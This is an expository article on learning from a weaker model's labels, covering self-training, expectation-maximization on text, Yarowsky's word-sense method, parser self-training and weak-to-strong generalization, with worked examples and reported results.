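# Learning from labels produced by a weaker model: self-training, co-training and pseudolabelling

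## How a weaker model's labels can train a stronger one

A supervised classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as e-mails that somebody has marked as spam or scanned characters that somebody has typed out. Examples are usually easy to collect, but a person has to label each one. Since the 1960s, engineers have reduced this work by using a model to produce some of the labels. They train a classifier on the labelled examples they have, run it on a larger unlabelled collection, and then train again using the classifier's predictions as the missing labels. The second model is often more accurate than the first, even though nobody has corrected the mistakes in its training labels.

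George Nagy and Glenn Shelton tried something close to this on printed characters at IBM in the mid-1960s, in an experiment Nagy described decades later in a retrospective for the International Association for Pattern Recognition. An ordinary classifier labelled a set of characters from a single source and got many wrong. Nagy and Shelton treated every label as correct anyway, designed a new classifier from those labels, and used it to relabel the whole set. The error rate fell, and it kept falling over further rounds. *Self-correcting 100-font classifier* (Baird and Nagy, 1994) repeated the test on 6.4 million artificially distorted images. Accuracy improved on 95 of 100 typefaces, and the error rate averaged over all 100 fell by a factor of 2.5.

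The teacher is the model whose predictions serve as training labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. They may be the same program one round apart, as in Nagy's experiment, or two models of very different size. A pseudolabel is a model's prediction used in training as if it were the true label, which is the correct answer as far as anyone knows. If the teacher is less capable than the student, the pseudolabel is also a weak label. A hard label names one class ("spam"), while a soft label gives every class a probability (0.8 spam, 0.2 not spam) and so shows how close the teacher came to choosing another class.

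Nagy and Shelton's procedure is a form of self-training, probably the oldest technique in semi-supervised learning, which is learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the opening chapter of a 2006 textbook, describes the standard loop. A classifier trains on the labelled examples and then labels some of the unlabelled ones. A new classifier trains on the original and newly labelled examples, then labels some more. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that stops when no unlabelled examples remain, or when none of those left passes the test for receiving a pseudolabel. Experiments with a stronger student often use only one round, in which the teacher labels everything and the student trains on the result.

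### The copying puzzle

If the teacher is right on 80% of examples and the student learns to reproduce its answers exactly, the student is right on the same 80%. Training pushes the student toward this result, because its loss on the pseudolabels is lowest when it matches all of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. The student can therefore improve on the teacher only if something stops it from matching the teacher's answers, mostly where those answers are wrong.

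*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* notes that unlabelled data have no effect on self-training if the learner just picks the rule with the fewest errors on its training set. Suppose the best available rule makes 5 errors on the labelled examples, and we use it to label 10,000 unlabelled ones. It still makes 5 errors on the enlarged set, because it agrees with its own labels. Every other rule makes at least 5 errors on the original examples alone, so the first rule is still a best choice.

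The conclusion depends on the learner. A method that looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin will move its boundary away from the new points, even though the old boundary produced their labels. That can help if the true division between the classes also runs through a sparse region. Amini and colleagues write that pseudolabelling every example in the first round would leave performance identical to the initial classifier's, but this is too strong as a general rule. Nagy and Shelton labelled every example in every round and their error rate fell, probably because the starting classifier was designed for print in general, while the redesigned one was based on the character shapes in this particular source.

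The IBM scheme's success was also partly luck. In *On Pattern Classification Algorithms*, Ho and Agrawala (1968) related it to a method that splits unlabelled points along the direction in which they spread out most. If the two classes sit at opposite ends of that direction, the split finds them. If the classes form two long parallel strips, the split cuts across both, and further rounds of relabelling won't necessarily correct the error.

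Later methods differ mainly in what they give the student besides the teacher's labels. The simplest addition is more examples. When the teacher's mistakes are scattered among correct labels, a student trained on a large collection will learn a rule that fits most of the labels instead of reproducing the mistakes. Another addition is a second view, which is a separate description of the same example, such as the links pointing to a web page as opposed to the page's text. With two views, one learner can correctly label examples that the other finds ambiguous. A third is noise during training, such as random distortion of the student's input images, which favours rules that give the same answer across many versions of an example and makes the teacher's individual mistakes harder to reproduce.

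The last addition is knowledge from pretraining. A large pretrained model may already represent the relevant distinction better than its teacher does, in which case the labels only have to indicate which distinction matters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hoped for this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they fine-tuned large language models on small models' answers. On their account, the teacher need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". They also note that the strong model could instead learn to imitate the weak one, including its errors.

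### Distillation and random label noise

The better-known practice of knowledge distillation also trains a student on a teacher's predictions, but the teacher is usually the more capable model. The aim is typically a smaller model that behaves like the large one, so a student that copied its teacher perfectly would be a complete success. Between distillation and the weak-to-strong setting are experiments in which the student is at least as capable as the teacher. Burns and colleagues cite two, by Furlanello and colleagues in 2018 and Xie and colleagues in 2020. In both, the student started from random weights and also had access to true labels. A student trained only on weak labels needs another way to correct its teacher's errors.

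The other related problem is learning from labels that are wrong at random, as when an annotator occasionally hits the wrong key. Angluin and Laird, in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a teacher who makes independent random errors, and analysed the strategy of choosing the rule that best agrees with the sample. Such errors do little harm when there are many similar examples. If each label on 1,000 nearly identical film reviews is flipped with probability 0.2, about 800 labels will still be right and the majority label will almost never be wrong. Collecting more reviews makes a wrong majority even less likely.

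A weak model's errors have a pattern. If it misreads sarcasm, it will mislabel most of the sarcastic reviews in the same direction, and a larger collection only teaches the student the wrong rule more clearly. Burns and colleagues call such errors "instance-dependent" and describe them as much harder to deal with than uniform noise. (Human annotators have patterned errors as well, so the line runs between kinds of error more than between people and machines.)

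A thought experiment in Ho and Agrawala compares a set of examples with true labels to one with labels drawn at random according to the correct class probabilities. If an input belongs to class A 70% of the time and class B otherwise, the drawn label is A with probability 0.7 and disagrees with the true label 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Yet with enough examples, a model can learn equally well from either set, because the pairs of input and label follow the same distribution in both.

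So the share of wrong labels is a poor measure of how much they harm the student. A teacher could be wrong on 42% of such examples without harming the student in the long run, while a teacher wrong on 10%, all of one type, could ruin the student's performance on that type. But drawing labels this way requires the correct probabilities, and a weak teacher has only its own estimates.

### From signal detectors to language models

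Histories of the subject usually begin with *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965), which deals with signal detection. A fixed pattern of unknown shape appears at random times in a noisy signal, and a machine has to report when it is present. If the shape is known, the optimal detector is a matched filter, which multiplies the signal by the pattern point by point, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

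Scudder analysed two machines that have to learn the shape. The "taught" machine receives the right answers from a teacher and converges to the matched filter with probability one. The "untaught" machine is the same device, but it learns from its own output instead of a teacher's answers. Scudder showed that it does not converge to the matched filter but performs almost as well in any practical case. Scudder also checked the calculated error rates of both machines against a simulation.

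A toy case, much simpler than Scudder's, shows how both findings can hold at once. Suppose the pattern is a single reading of height 2, present half the time, in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that has the right height sets its threshold at 1 and errs on 15.9% of trials. An untaught detector instead estimates the height by averaging every reading that it has itself labelled "present", and sets its threshold at half the estimate. That average leaves out the faint patterns it missed and includes the noise it mistook for patterns, so the estimate is too high. It settles at about 2.23, and more data does not correct it. This permanent bias raises the threshold only to about 1.12, where the error rate is 16.0%, a tenth of a percentage point higher than with the right height.

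Fralick (1967), in *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher*, described a machine that keeps a probability distribution over whatever is unknown, such as a signal's amplitude, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, without committing to any labels. A naive implementation is impractical because *n* unlabelled observations from two classes allow 2^*n* possible labellings, and Ho and Agrawala mention a 1962 scheme by Daly whose computation grew exponentially. Fralick derived a recursive equation that a fairly simple system of finite size can carry out, and applied it to a receiver that detects signals of unknown amplitude.

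Ho and Agrawala also show algebraically how missing labels slow learning. With a teacher, an observation multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by *A*/*B*, where *A* reflects how well that hypothesis predicts the observation and *B* how well the hypotheses predict it on average. Without a teacher, the observation might have come from the other class, so a term *C* for that possibility is added to the numerator and denominator, giving (*A* + *C*)/(*B* + *C*). With *A* = 0.6 and *B* = *C* = 0.3, the factor drops from 2 to 1.5. The machine still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. However, it learns nothing if it starts with identical distributions for two equally common classes, because nothing then distinguishes one class from the other. A few labelled examples at the start are enough to separate them, and the machine can then go on learning while in use.

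Agrawala returned to hard labels in a 1970 paper on learning with a "probabilistic teacher". The machine draws each label at random, using the class probabilities it has computed so far, and learns from the example as though the label were given. This makes the thought experiment about drawn labels practical by using estimated probabilities in place of the correct ones.

During the 1970s, statisticians developed the soft-label approach, fitting one bell curve per class to labelled and unlabelled points together. According to *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the term "semi-supervised" in its present sense seems to date from 1992, in work by Merz and colleagues. Interest revived soon afterwards because of language problems, where text was plentiful and labels were scarce. Yarowsky published a self-training method for word meanings in 1995, and Blum and Mitchell introduced co-training,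 in which two learners label examples for each other, in 1998. Neural networks became the usual students in the following decades. Tarvainen and Valpola published Mean Teacher in 2017, and Xie and colleagues published their student networks for image recognition in 2020.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues departed from earlier work by using a pretrained student far more capable than its teacher. They wanted to study how people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves, with the small model standing in for the people. Theoretical work followed within a year. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) cites frameworks by Lang, Charikar and Somerstep, each with colleagues, and examines which properties of the data make weak-to-strong generalization possible. It also traces the idea of training good models on less labelled data back to Scudder.

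### Performance gap recovered

To say how much a student gained, one needs something to compare it with besides the teacher. Burns and colleagues measure three models. The teacher is a small pretrained model, which they fine-tune on true labels and then run over examples held out from its training. The student is a large pretrained model fine-tuned on those predictions. The ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on true labels, as an estimate of what it can do on the task with good supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

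PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. A teacher at 88%, a student at 89% and a ceiling at 90% also give 0.5, though the student gained only one point. PGR also requires true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so researchers can't compute it on tasks where nobody can check the answers, which is the case Burns and colleagues ultimately care about.

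## Deciding whether unlabelled examples can help

Unlabelled examples show which inputs are common and which are rare. This can improve a classifier only if the frequency of inputs is related to their labels. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* states the condition formally: knowing p(*x*), how often each input *x* occurs, must help in working out p(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label *y* for that input. Otherwise, unlabelled examples don't help, and they can pull the classifier away from a good rule it learned from the labelled ones.

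### Clusters and gaps

The most popular assumption linking the distribution of inputs to their labels is the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. A class can have several clusters (sevens with a crossbar and sevens without), so long as a cluster rarely mixes classes. An equivalent assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes lies where few inputs fall, since a boundary through a crowded region would split a cluster. The textbook's example is telling a handwritten 0 from a 1. An image on the boundary would look something like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. Some later methods also favour boundaries in sparse regions. Entropy minimization, for example, does this by rewarding a network for confident predictions on unlabelled inputs.

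If the examples form easily found clusters that each contain a single class, one true label per cluster is enough to label them all. Pseudolabels are less reliable than true labels, but those within a cluster can be combined.

Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 inputs in 100 clusters of ten, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. The teacher labels 8 of 10 inputs correctly in 90 clusters but only 3 of 10 in the other ten, so it gets 720 + 30 = 750 right, or 75%. A student that must give every input in a cluster the same label fits the teacher's labels best by choosing the majority label in each cluster. It then gets all 900 inputs right in the first 90 clusters, but its accuracy in the other ten is zero, compared with the teacher's 30%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it was trained only on the teacher's labels.

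The student gains here only because good clusters are common. If a share *g* of the clusters is good, the teacher's accuracy is 0.3 + 0.5*g* and the student's is *g*, so the student wins only when *g* is above 60%. With 50 good clusters and 50 bad ones, the teacher scores 55% and the student 50%. (Real students don't have to treat a cluster as a block, and later proofs use a looser condition called expansion, which concerns how many correctly labelled neighbours the wrongly labelled examples have.)

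### Expectation-maximization as soft self-training

Another way to link inputs and labels is to assume a model of how the data arise. The naive Bayes model of text is a very crude example. It generates a document by choosing a class at random, according to the class probabilities, and then drawing each word independently from that class's distribution over words. The model ignores word order, but under it, documents from the same class should form a cluster with similar word counts.

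Expectation-maximization (EM) fits a model like this to labelled and unlabelled documents together. It starts by estimating the dice from the labelled documents alone. The expectation step uses the current model to give every unlabelled document a probability for each class. The maximization step re-estimates the dice from all the documents, using those probabilities as fractional counts. If an unlabelled page has probability 0.8 of being a course page and contains "homework" five times, it adds four occurrences to the course die and one in total to the others. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

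This is self-training with soft labels, where the model relabels everything each round. Unlike most self-training, it has a known objective, the probability of the data under the model (strictly, that probability combined with a prior over the dice), which no round can lower. It can still stop at a local maximum, and a more probable model needn't be a more accurate classifier.

*Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM* (Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, 2000) tests EM on three text collections. In one run on university web pages, the model started with a single labelled page per class. Its course page described an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth, so the words it first ranked as the best signs of a course page included "intelligence", "artificial" and "dartmouth". After two rounds with 2,500 unlabelled pages, the list included "lecture", "homework", "due"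 and "exam". The model could learn these words without another label because they tend to appear on the same pages as the first ones. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% by the time EM converged.

The main experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a set of about 20,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups, and the task was to identify each post's group. Nigam and colleagues tested on the latest 20% of posts in each group, so the classifier had to label later posts after learning from earlier ones. They used 10,000 of the remaining posts as unlabelled data and drew labelled sets of various sizes from the rest, averaging results over up to ten sets per size. For the web pages, they tested on one university's computer science department at a time and trained on pages from elsewhere.

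| Collection | True labels | Naive Bayes, labels only | With EM | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 20% | 35% | −19% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 300 | 52% | 66% | −29% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,500 | 76% | 78% | −8% |
| University web pages | 4 | 40% | 55% | −25% |
| University web pages | 240 | 81% | 79% | +11% |

Naive Bayes needed 2,000 labelled posts to reach 70% accuracy on the newsgroups, while EM, which also used unlabelled posts, needed 600. More unlabelled posts usually helped, but adding a small number of them to a small labelled set reduced accuracy. Nigam and colleagues suspect that overconfidence caused the drop. Naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, so it gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, and a small unlabelled set can't smooth this out.

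### When the assumptions are wrong

In the last row of the table, naive Bayes already had decent estimates from 240 labelled web pages, and adding 2,500 unlabelled pages made them worse. The unlabelled pages carried 91% of the weight, so EM mostly clustered pages by their words, and those clusters didn't quite match the four classes.

"Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning", Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen's chapter in a 2006 textbook, describes how unlabelled data can degrade generative classifiers. Training on a labelled example favours parameters that make the input and its label jointly probable, while training on an unlabelled example favours parameters that make the input alone probable. The same parameters are best for both if the model is correct, but the best parameters can differ if it is wrong. In that case, each extra unlabelled example pulls the estimate towards parameters that describe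 the inputs well, even if they predict the labels less accurately.

The toy signal detector from the previous section can fail in this way. When a pattern of height 2 appeared in half the readings, the best threshold was 1. The average of all the readings was also 1, so a detector built on the assumption that the pattern appears half the time can find the threshold without any labels. If the pattern actually appears in only 20% of readings, the average falls to 0.4, and the same detector will put its threshold there. It will then misclassify about 29% of readings, compared with about 11% at the best threshold, near 1.7, and 20% for always answering "absent". More unlabelled readings would only bring its threshold closer to 0.4.

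In the web-page experiment, Nigam and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by giving each unlabelled page less weight. They chose the weight by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each labelled page in turn after removing that page's word counts. With 240 labelled pages, this cut the unlabelled pages' share of the total weight from 91% to 5%, and accuracy was 82%. That is better than ordinary EM, but not significantly better than the 81% from ignoring the unlabelled pages.

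Whether unlabelled examples help can depend on the model. *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM* (Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell, 2006) reports results for separating one topic from all others in Reuters newswire stories, using 10 positive and 40 negative labelled stories and 7,000 unlabelled ones. On the "acq" topic, EM lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 81.3%. The model used a single word distribution for all the negative stories, which covered up to 89 topics, and it gave the data a higher probability when many of those stories were grouped with the positives. With ten word distributions for the negative class, accuracy rose to 93.1%.

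That last figure slightly overstates the accuracy, because it uses the number of dice that worked best on the test set. With the number chosen by cross-validation, accuracy on this topic was 91.1%. The cross-validated version beat plain naive Bayes on six of the ten topics tested and lost on the other four.

Low-density separation can also fail, even when each class forms its own cluster. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál use the toy detector, with its pattern restored to half the readings, as one of their counterexamples. The two bell curves overlap so much that their sum has a single peak at 1, so the best threshold is where the data are densest. A method that places the threshold in a sparse region will move it away from that point.

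In their next example, the gap exists but is in the wrong place. One class is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold is near 1.7, but the sparsest point between the peaks is near 2.4, because the wider class spreads further to the left. Ben-David and colleagues give the errors as 0.17 and 0.21. These are sums of the two classes' error rates, so if the classes are equally common, the overall rates are about 8.5% and 10.7%. The loss is modest, but a supervised learner with enough labels would avoid it. They also draw a pair of single-peaked distributions for which a threshold at the sparsest point makes about twice as many errors as the best one.

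### How much unlabelled data can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues also asked what unlabelled data can guarantee without any assumptions about the labels. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of p(*x*), which is more than any real collection of unlabelled data could provide, and counted how many labelled examples it still needed. In the simplest problem, inputs are numbers and everything up to some unknown threshold is positive.

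The proof rescales the number line, stretching it where inputs are crowded and squeezing it where they are sparse, until the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A threshold is still a threshold after rescaling, so learning one is exactly as hard under any smooth distribution, however clustered, as under the even one, which has no gaps from which to guess where the threshold is.

Knowing p(*x*) still helps a little. The labelled examples show that the threshold lies between the largest known positive and the smallest known negative. A simple supervised learner puts its threshold at the lower end of this interval. A learner that knows p(*x*) can choose the point with half of the interval's inputs on each side, so it never gets more than half of them wrong. To have error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the supervised learner needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels, and the learner that knows p(*x*)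 needs about half as many. For an error of 0.1% with 95% confidence, they need roughly 3,000 and 1,500 labels respectively.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that no method can improve more than slightly on this factor of two. They found that with noisy labels, unlabelled examples again reduce the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor, for thresholds and for rules made of several intervals. They conjectured that the same holds for every class of rules.

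*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) took up the conjecture and presented a result in the other direction. *Unlabeled data*, a 2008 analysis, identified large classes of problems where semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning on finite samples. This is compatible with the proof about thresholds, which is a worst-case result that requires the learner to cope with every possible threshold, including one that runs through the middle of a cluster. The proof doesn't apply when there is good reason to rule out thresholds like that.

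Ben-David and colleagues considered a formal cluster assumption, in which each connected dense region has a single best label, and argued that even then unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of *d*, the number of input dimensions. This limit means no saving for one-dimensional inputs, but it allows a large saving for images or text, which have thousands of dimensions.

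### Whether the label causes the input

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed using cause and effect to judge which real problems are likely to have the right structure for unlabelled examples to help. In causal learning the inputs cause the label, as in predicting a crop's yield from rainfall. In anticausal learning the label causes the inputs. For example, a person's decision to write a 7 produces the strokes in the image.

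The argument rests on the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the parts of a causal description "do not inform or influence each other" (*Towards Causal Representation Learning*, 2021). For example, measuring rainfall at a thousand more farms shows how common dry years are, but not how a dry year affects wheat. So p(*x*) carries no information about p(*y*|*x*), and semi-supervised learning should fail.

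For handwriting, the independent parts are how often people write each digit and how each digit looks on paper. Together, they determine both the distribution of images and the rule for getting from an image back to a digit. The images can therefore contain information about the rule, but they don't necessarily. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) says only that semi-supervised learning is possible "in principle" in this direction.

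The evidence for this is only suggestive. Schölkopf and colleagues ran no new experiments, but re-examined results from three earlier studies and found them consistent with the hypothesis. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for language tasks. In *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) studied a very simple case, in which *y* is an increasing function of *x* without noise. They proved that unlabelled data help in this case if and only if a mathematical version of the independence condition fails, which they expect only in the anticausal direction.

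The rule is harder to use than it sounds, for two reasons. First, "useless" here means useless for learning p(*y*|*x*). Halving the interval in the threshold problem requires only knowing where inputs fall, so unlabelled examples can give a small saving whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Second, it isn't always clear what the label is. The label on a film review could be the critic's opinion, which causes the text, or a stranger's judgement of the text, which the text causes.

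### Checks to run first

Ben-David and colleagues complain that there is no reliable way to test whether the common assumptions hold for a given problem. The complaint is fair, and unlabelled data alone can't show whether they hold. A small set of true labels, kept out of training, can at least catch some of the cases where unlabelled examples make the model worse.

The easiest check is to train on half the available labels and then on all of them. If accuracy barely changes, the classifier is near its plateau and unlabelled examples can add little, as with the 5,500 labelled newsgroup posts.

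The next step is to cluster the inputs and look up a few true labels in each cluster. Mixed labels within clusters are evidence against the cluster assumption. If the clusters look pure, one can then compare the teacher's majority label in each cluster with the true one. In the 100-cluster example, one true label per cluster would reveal all ten bad clusters, which the teacher's overall accuracy of 75% does not reveal. Checking only 20 clusters at random would miss all ten about 10% of the time.

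Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell's chapter describes a more direct test for generative models, which is to fit the model on several different labelled sets and check whether the fits that make the data more probable are also more accurate on held-out examples. On 20 Newsgroups the correlation was 0.98. On the Reuters "acq" topic it was −0.99, so EM was making the classifier less accurate as it made the data more probable. Using ten word distributions for the negative class changed that correlation to 0.55. Comparing the class proportions in the model's predictions with those in a random labelled sample is also useful, and would have caught the detector that assumed its pattern appeared half the time.

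Finally, one can compare several weights for the unlabelled examples in cross-validation, including zero. If zero gives the best results, it is better to leave them out. This works poorly with only a handful of labels, which is when unlabelled data could help most, because cross-validation then has too little labelled data to compare the weights reliably.

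## Labelling, selecting and retraining: self-training

When unlabelled examples look likely to help, self-training is the simplest way to use them. Programs differ in detail, but most run a loop like this one:

1. Get the first labels. Someone labels a few examples by hand, or writes a simple rule that labels the easy ones.
2. Train a classifier on all the examples that currently have labels. Pseudolabelled examples can count for less than hand-labelled ones.
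3. Run the classifier on the remaining examples, and record a predicted class and a confidence for each.
4. Keep some of the predictions as pseudolabels. The program can use a threshold (everything above 95% confidence) or a quota (the 100 most confident examples in each class).
5. Decide what happens to earlier pseudolabels. They can be permanent, they can change class, or the program can withdraw them when the confidence drops.
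6. Return to step 2, and stop when no new example qualifies, when the labels stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

A low threshold in step 4 lets in more wrong labels, while a high one relies heavily on the classifier's confidence, which can be badly off after training on only a few labelled examples. The best threshold may also change from round to round. Amini and colleagues describe several ways to choose it. Some programs set the threshold at the classifier's average prediction for each class. Others take a fixed share of the most confident examples and raise the share every round. For classifiers that combine the votes of many simpler models, a formula bounds the error rate among the selected examples, and the program can choose the threshold that minimizes this bound.

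Using a single threshold for every class can also distort the proportions of the classes. Suppose 10% of a collection of e-mails is spam, and the first classifier is rarely sure about spam. A 95% threshold might admit 900 ordinary e-mails and only 10 spam ones. The next classifier would train on pseudolabels that are about 1% spam, and would probably recognise even less of it. A quota of one spam e-mail for every nine ordinary ones prevents this, but it requires knowing the true proportions and accepting doubtful examples when the good ones run out.

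If labels are permanent, the loop has to end, because each round uses up part of a finite collection. But an early mistake then stays in the training set for every later round. If the program can withdraw labels, it may undo such mistakes, and the best-known early example of self-training on text depends on this.

### Two meanings of "plant"

In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) set out to distinguish the senses of ambiguous English words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. "Plant" appeared 7,538 times in Yarowsky's collection of news articles, scientific abstracts, novels and transcripts.

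Instead of labelling uses one by one, Yarowsky chose two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", and used them to label every "plant" that had one of them nearby. This labelled 82 uses as living plants and 106 as factories, and left 7,350 (98%) unlabelled.

The classifier is a decision list, a ranked list of rules such as "if 'animal' appears within ten words, the sense is *living*". The rules depend on position, because "pesticide plant" and "plant pesticide" point to different senses. A rule's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two senses' probabilities given the clue.

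Many clues appear with only one sense in the training data, which would make the ratio infinite, so the program smooths the counts. Suppose it adds 0.1 to each count (Yarowsky's own smoothing is more elaborate). A clue seen with 50 living plants and no factories then scores ln(50.1/0.1) = 6.2. One seen with 2 living plants and no factories scores 3.0, so the clue with more evidence ranks higher.

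To classify a new use of "plant", the program applies only the highest-ranked rule that matches. Nearby words tend to repeat the same information, so adding up their scores as if they were independent would produce the kind of overconfidence that Nigam and colleagues suspected in naive Bayes.

The first list had "plant life" and "manufacturing plant" at the top because "life" and "manufacturing" were the seed words. Further down were "animal", "equipment", "employee" and "assembly plant", which were not seeds. The program applied this list to all 7,538 examples, kept the labels whose probability was above a threshold, and built a new list from the larger labelled set. It repeated this until the labels stopped changing. By then the top rules included "plant growth", "car" and "union", and the two seed words were no longer among them.

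An example in this scheme keeps its label only while the label's probability stays above the threshold. If new examples show that the clue behind a label is unreliable, the example goes back to the unlabelled pool, and a later round may give it the other sense. When there are several seed words, even a seed can end up as evidence for the opposite sense. Some wrong clues still persist, so Yarowsky also randomly varied the threshold, and widened the window of nearby words after the labels had settled.

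The other safeguard is a check on whole documents. In Yarowsky's 37,232 hand-labelled examples of ten ambiguous words, a word that appeared more than once in a document had that document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. In one document, the program had labelled three uses of "plant" as living and a fourth, in the phrase "plant parts", as a factory. The check changed the fourth to living. It can also label uses that no rule covers, and so introduce new clues. In another document, it extended the living sense to a sentence about plant egg cells, which added the word "cell" as a clue in the next decision list. About half of the examples have no other use of the word in the same document, so the check doesn't apply to them.

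Yarowsky tested several versions on 12 words. The table gives the average accuracy and the results for two of the words, "plant" and "sake" (benefit, or the Japanese drink).

| Method | 12 words | "plant" | "sake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commoner sense | 63.9% | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Supervised decision list | 96.1% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Self-training, two seed words | 90.6% | 97.1% | 59.6% |
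| Self-training, dictionary seeds | 94.8% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| The same, with the document check at the end | 96.1% | 98.3% | 96.1% |
| The same, with the document check every round | 96.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

The 96.5% in the last row is higher than the supervised 96.1%, but the comparison is uneven because only the self-trained program used the document check. That program also started from words in dictionary definitions of each sense, not from two seed words. Without the document check, the best self-trained version averaged 95.5%, using nearby words that a person had quickly sorted by sense. So self-training came within 0.6 percentage points of supervised training on the same information, with a small fraction of the labelling effort.

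The results for "sake" show how much self-training depends on the first labels. With two seed words, the program did worse than always answering "benefit". Leaving this word out raises the two-seed average from 90.6% to 93.5%. Better seeds fixed the problem completely, but the loop alone did not, even though it could repeatedly withdraw labels.

The improvement over the starting rule is still striking. The seed words covered only 2.5% of the uses of "plant", and two-seed training ended with 97.1% of all uses right. This was possible because most sentences contain several clues to the same sense, so a label based on one clue can teach the program about the others. (One can also treat the nearby words and the rest of the document as two views of the same example, which is the idea behind co-training.)

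### What the loop optimizes

Yarowsky gave no proof that the loop would improve anything. Abney (2004), in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, looked for a quantity that falls with every round, as a training loss does in ordinary supervised learning. The candidate is the cross-entropy between the labels and the classifier's predictions, added up over all examples, with or without labels:

*H* = −Σₓ Σⱼ φₓ(*j*) log πₓ(*j*)

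Here πₓ(*j*) is the probability the classifier assigns to class *j* for example *x*. If *x* has a label, φₓ is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. If it has no label, φₓ is spread evenly over the classes.

With two classes and natural logarithms, an unlabelled example contributes 0.69 to *H* when the classifier gives each class 0.5. If a round of training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the contribution rises to 1.20, because confident predictions fit an even split badly. The program then labels the example with the favoured class, and the contribution drops to 0.11. Abney proved that, in general, training can raise the contribution of unlabelled examples, but labelling them more than offsets the rise.

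Abney could prove nothing about the original algorithm, so the proof applies to a modified version. This version has no confidence threshold, since a threshold can stop the loop before it reaches a minimum of *H*. A labelled example can change class but can't become unlabelled again. The classifier averages its rules instead of using only the best one. With these changes and a training step based on expectation-maximization, *H* falls in every round until it reaches a critical point. Variants with a training step closer to Yarowsky's reduce a related quantity, *K*, which is an upper bound on *H*. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* later extended the analysis to objectives based on a more general measure of distance between probability distributions.

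The quantity *K* helps explain why the method suits language. It falls as each clue points more firmly to one sense, and as the clues within an example agree more with each other. Lowering *K* is a reasonable aim in text, where clues are plentiful and usually agree.

But neither quantity measures accuracy. Apart from the first labels, they compare the classifier with labels that it produced, so a classifier that is confidently and consistently wrong can score very well. EM had the same problem on the Reuters "acq" stories, where better-fitting models were less accurate. Abney's proofs also leave out the threshold and the withdrawal of labels, which Yarowsky relied on to correct mistakes, so they explain the loop's convergence better than its accuracy.

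### Parsers that train on their own output

Self-training had a poor reputation in parsing for about ten years. A parser takes a sentence and produces a tree that shows which words form phrases and how the phrases fit together. Even a good parser gets part of many trees wrong, and one would expect a parser trained on those trees to learn the mistakes.

In *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, Charniak (1997) trained a parser on about a million words of hand-parsed text from the *Wall Street Journal*, ran it on 30 million more, and treated every resulting tree as correct. Parsing researchers score trees by precision, the share of the parser's phrases that are right, and recall, the share of the right phrases that it finds. On sentences of up to 40 words, the average of the two rose from 86.95% to 87.45%. Charniak attributed about 0.4 points of the gain to the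 extra text and the rest to another change.

Later accounts of this result gave a smaller gain or none. Sarkar and Haffari, in *Inductive Semi-supervised Learning with Applicability to NLP*, put it at 0.2 to 0.4 points, and a 2008 paper that Charniak co-wrote states that the new model "did not improve on the original model". Other groups found that self-training either didn't help or did real harm.

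McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, got a clear improvement by changing which part of the parser chose the labels. Their parser had two stages. The first proposed its 50 most probable trees for a sentence, and the second, a reranker, picked one using about 1.3 million features, many of which the first stage could not represent. After training both stages on about 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, they ran the parser on *Los Angeles Times* articles and retrained only the first stage. They compared two sets of pseudolabels: the first stage's highest-ranked trees and the reranker's picks.

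The scores here are f-scores, a type of average of precision and recall. On one held-out section of the *Journal*, the first stage initially scored 90.3. Adding 1.5 million sentences with the trees it scored highest lowered this to 90.0. Adding the same number with the trees the reranker ranked first instead raised the score from 90.3 to 90.8, and adding two million raised it to 91.0.

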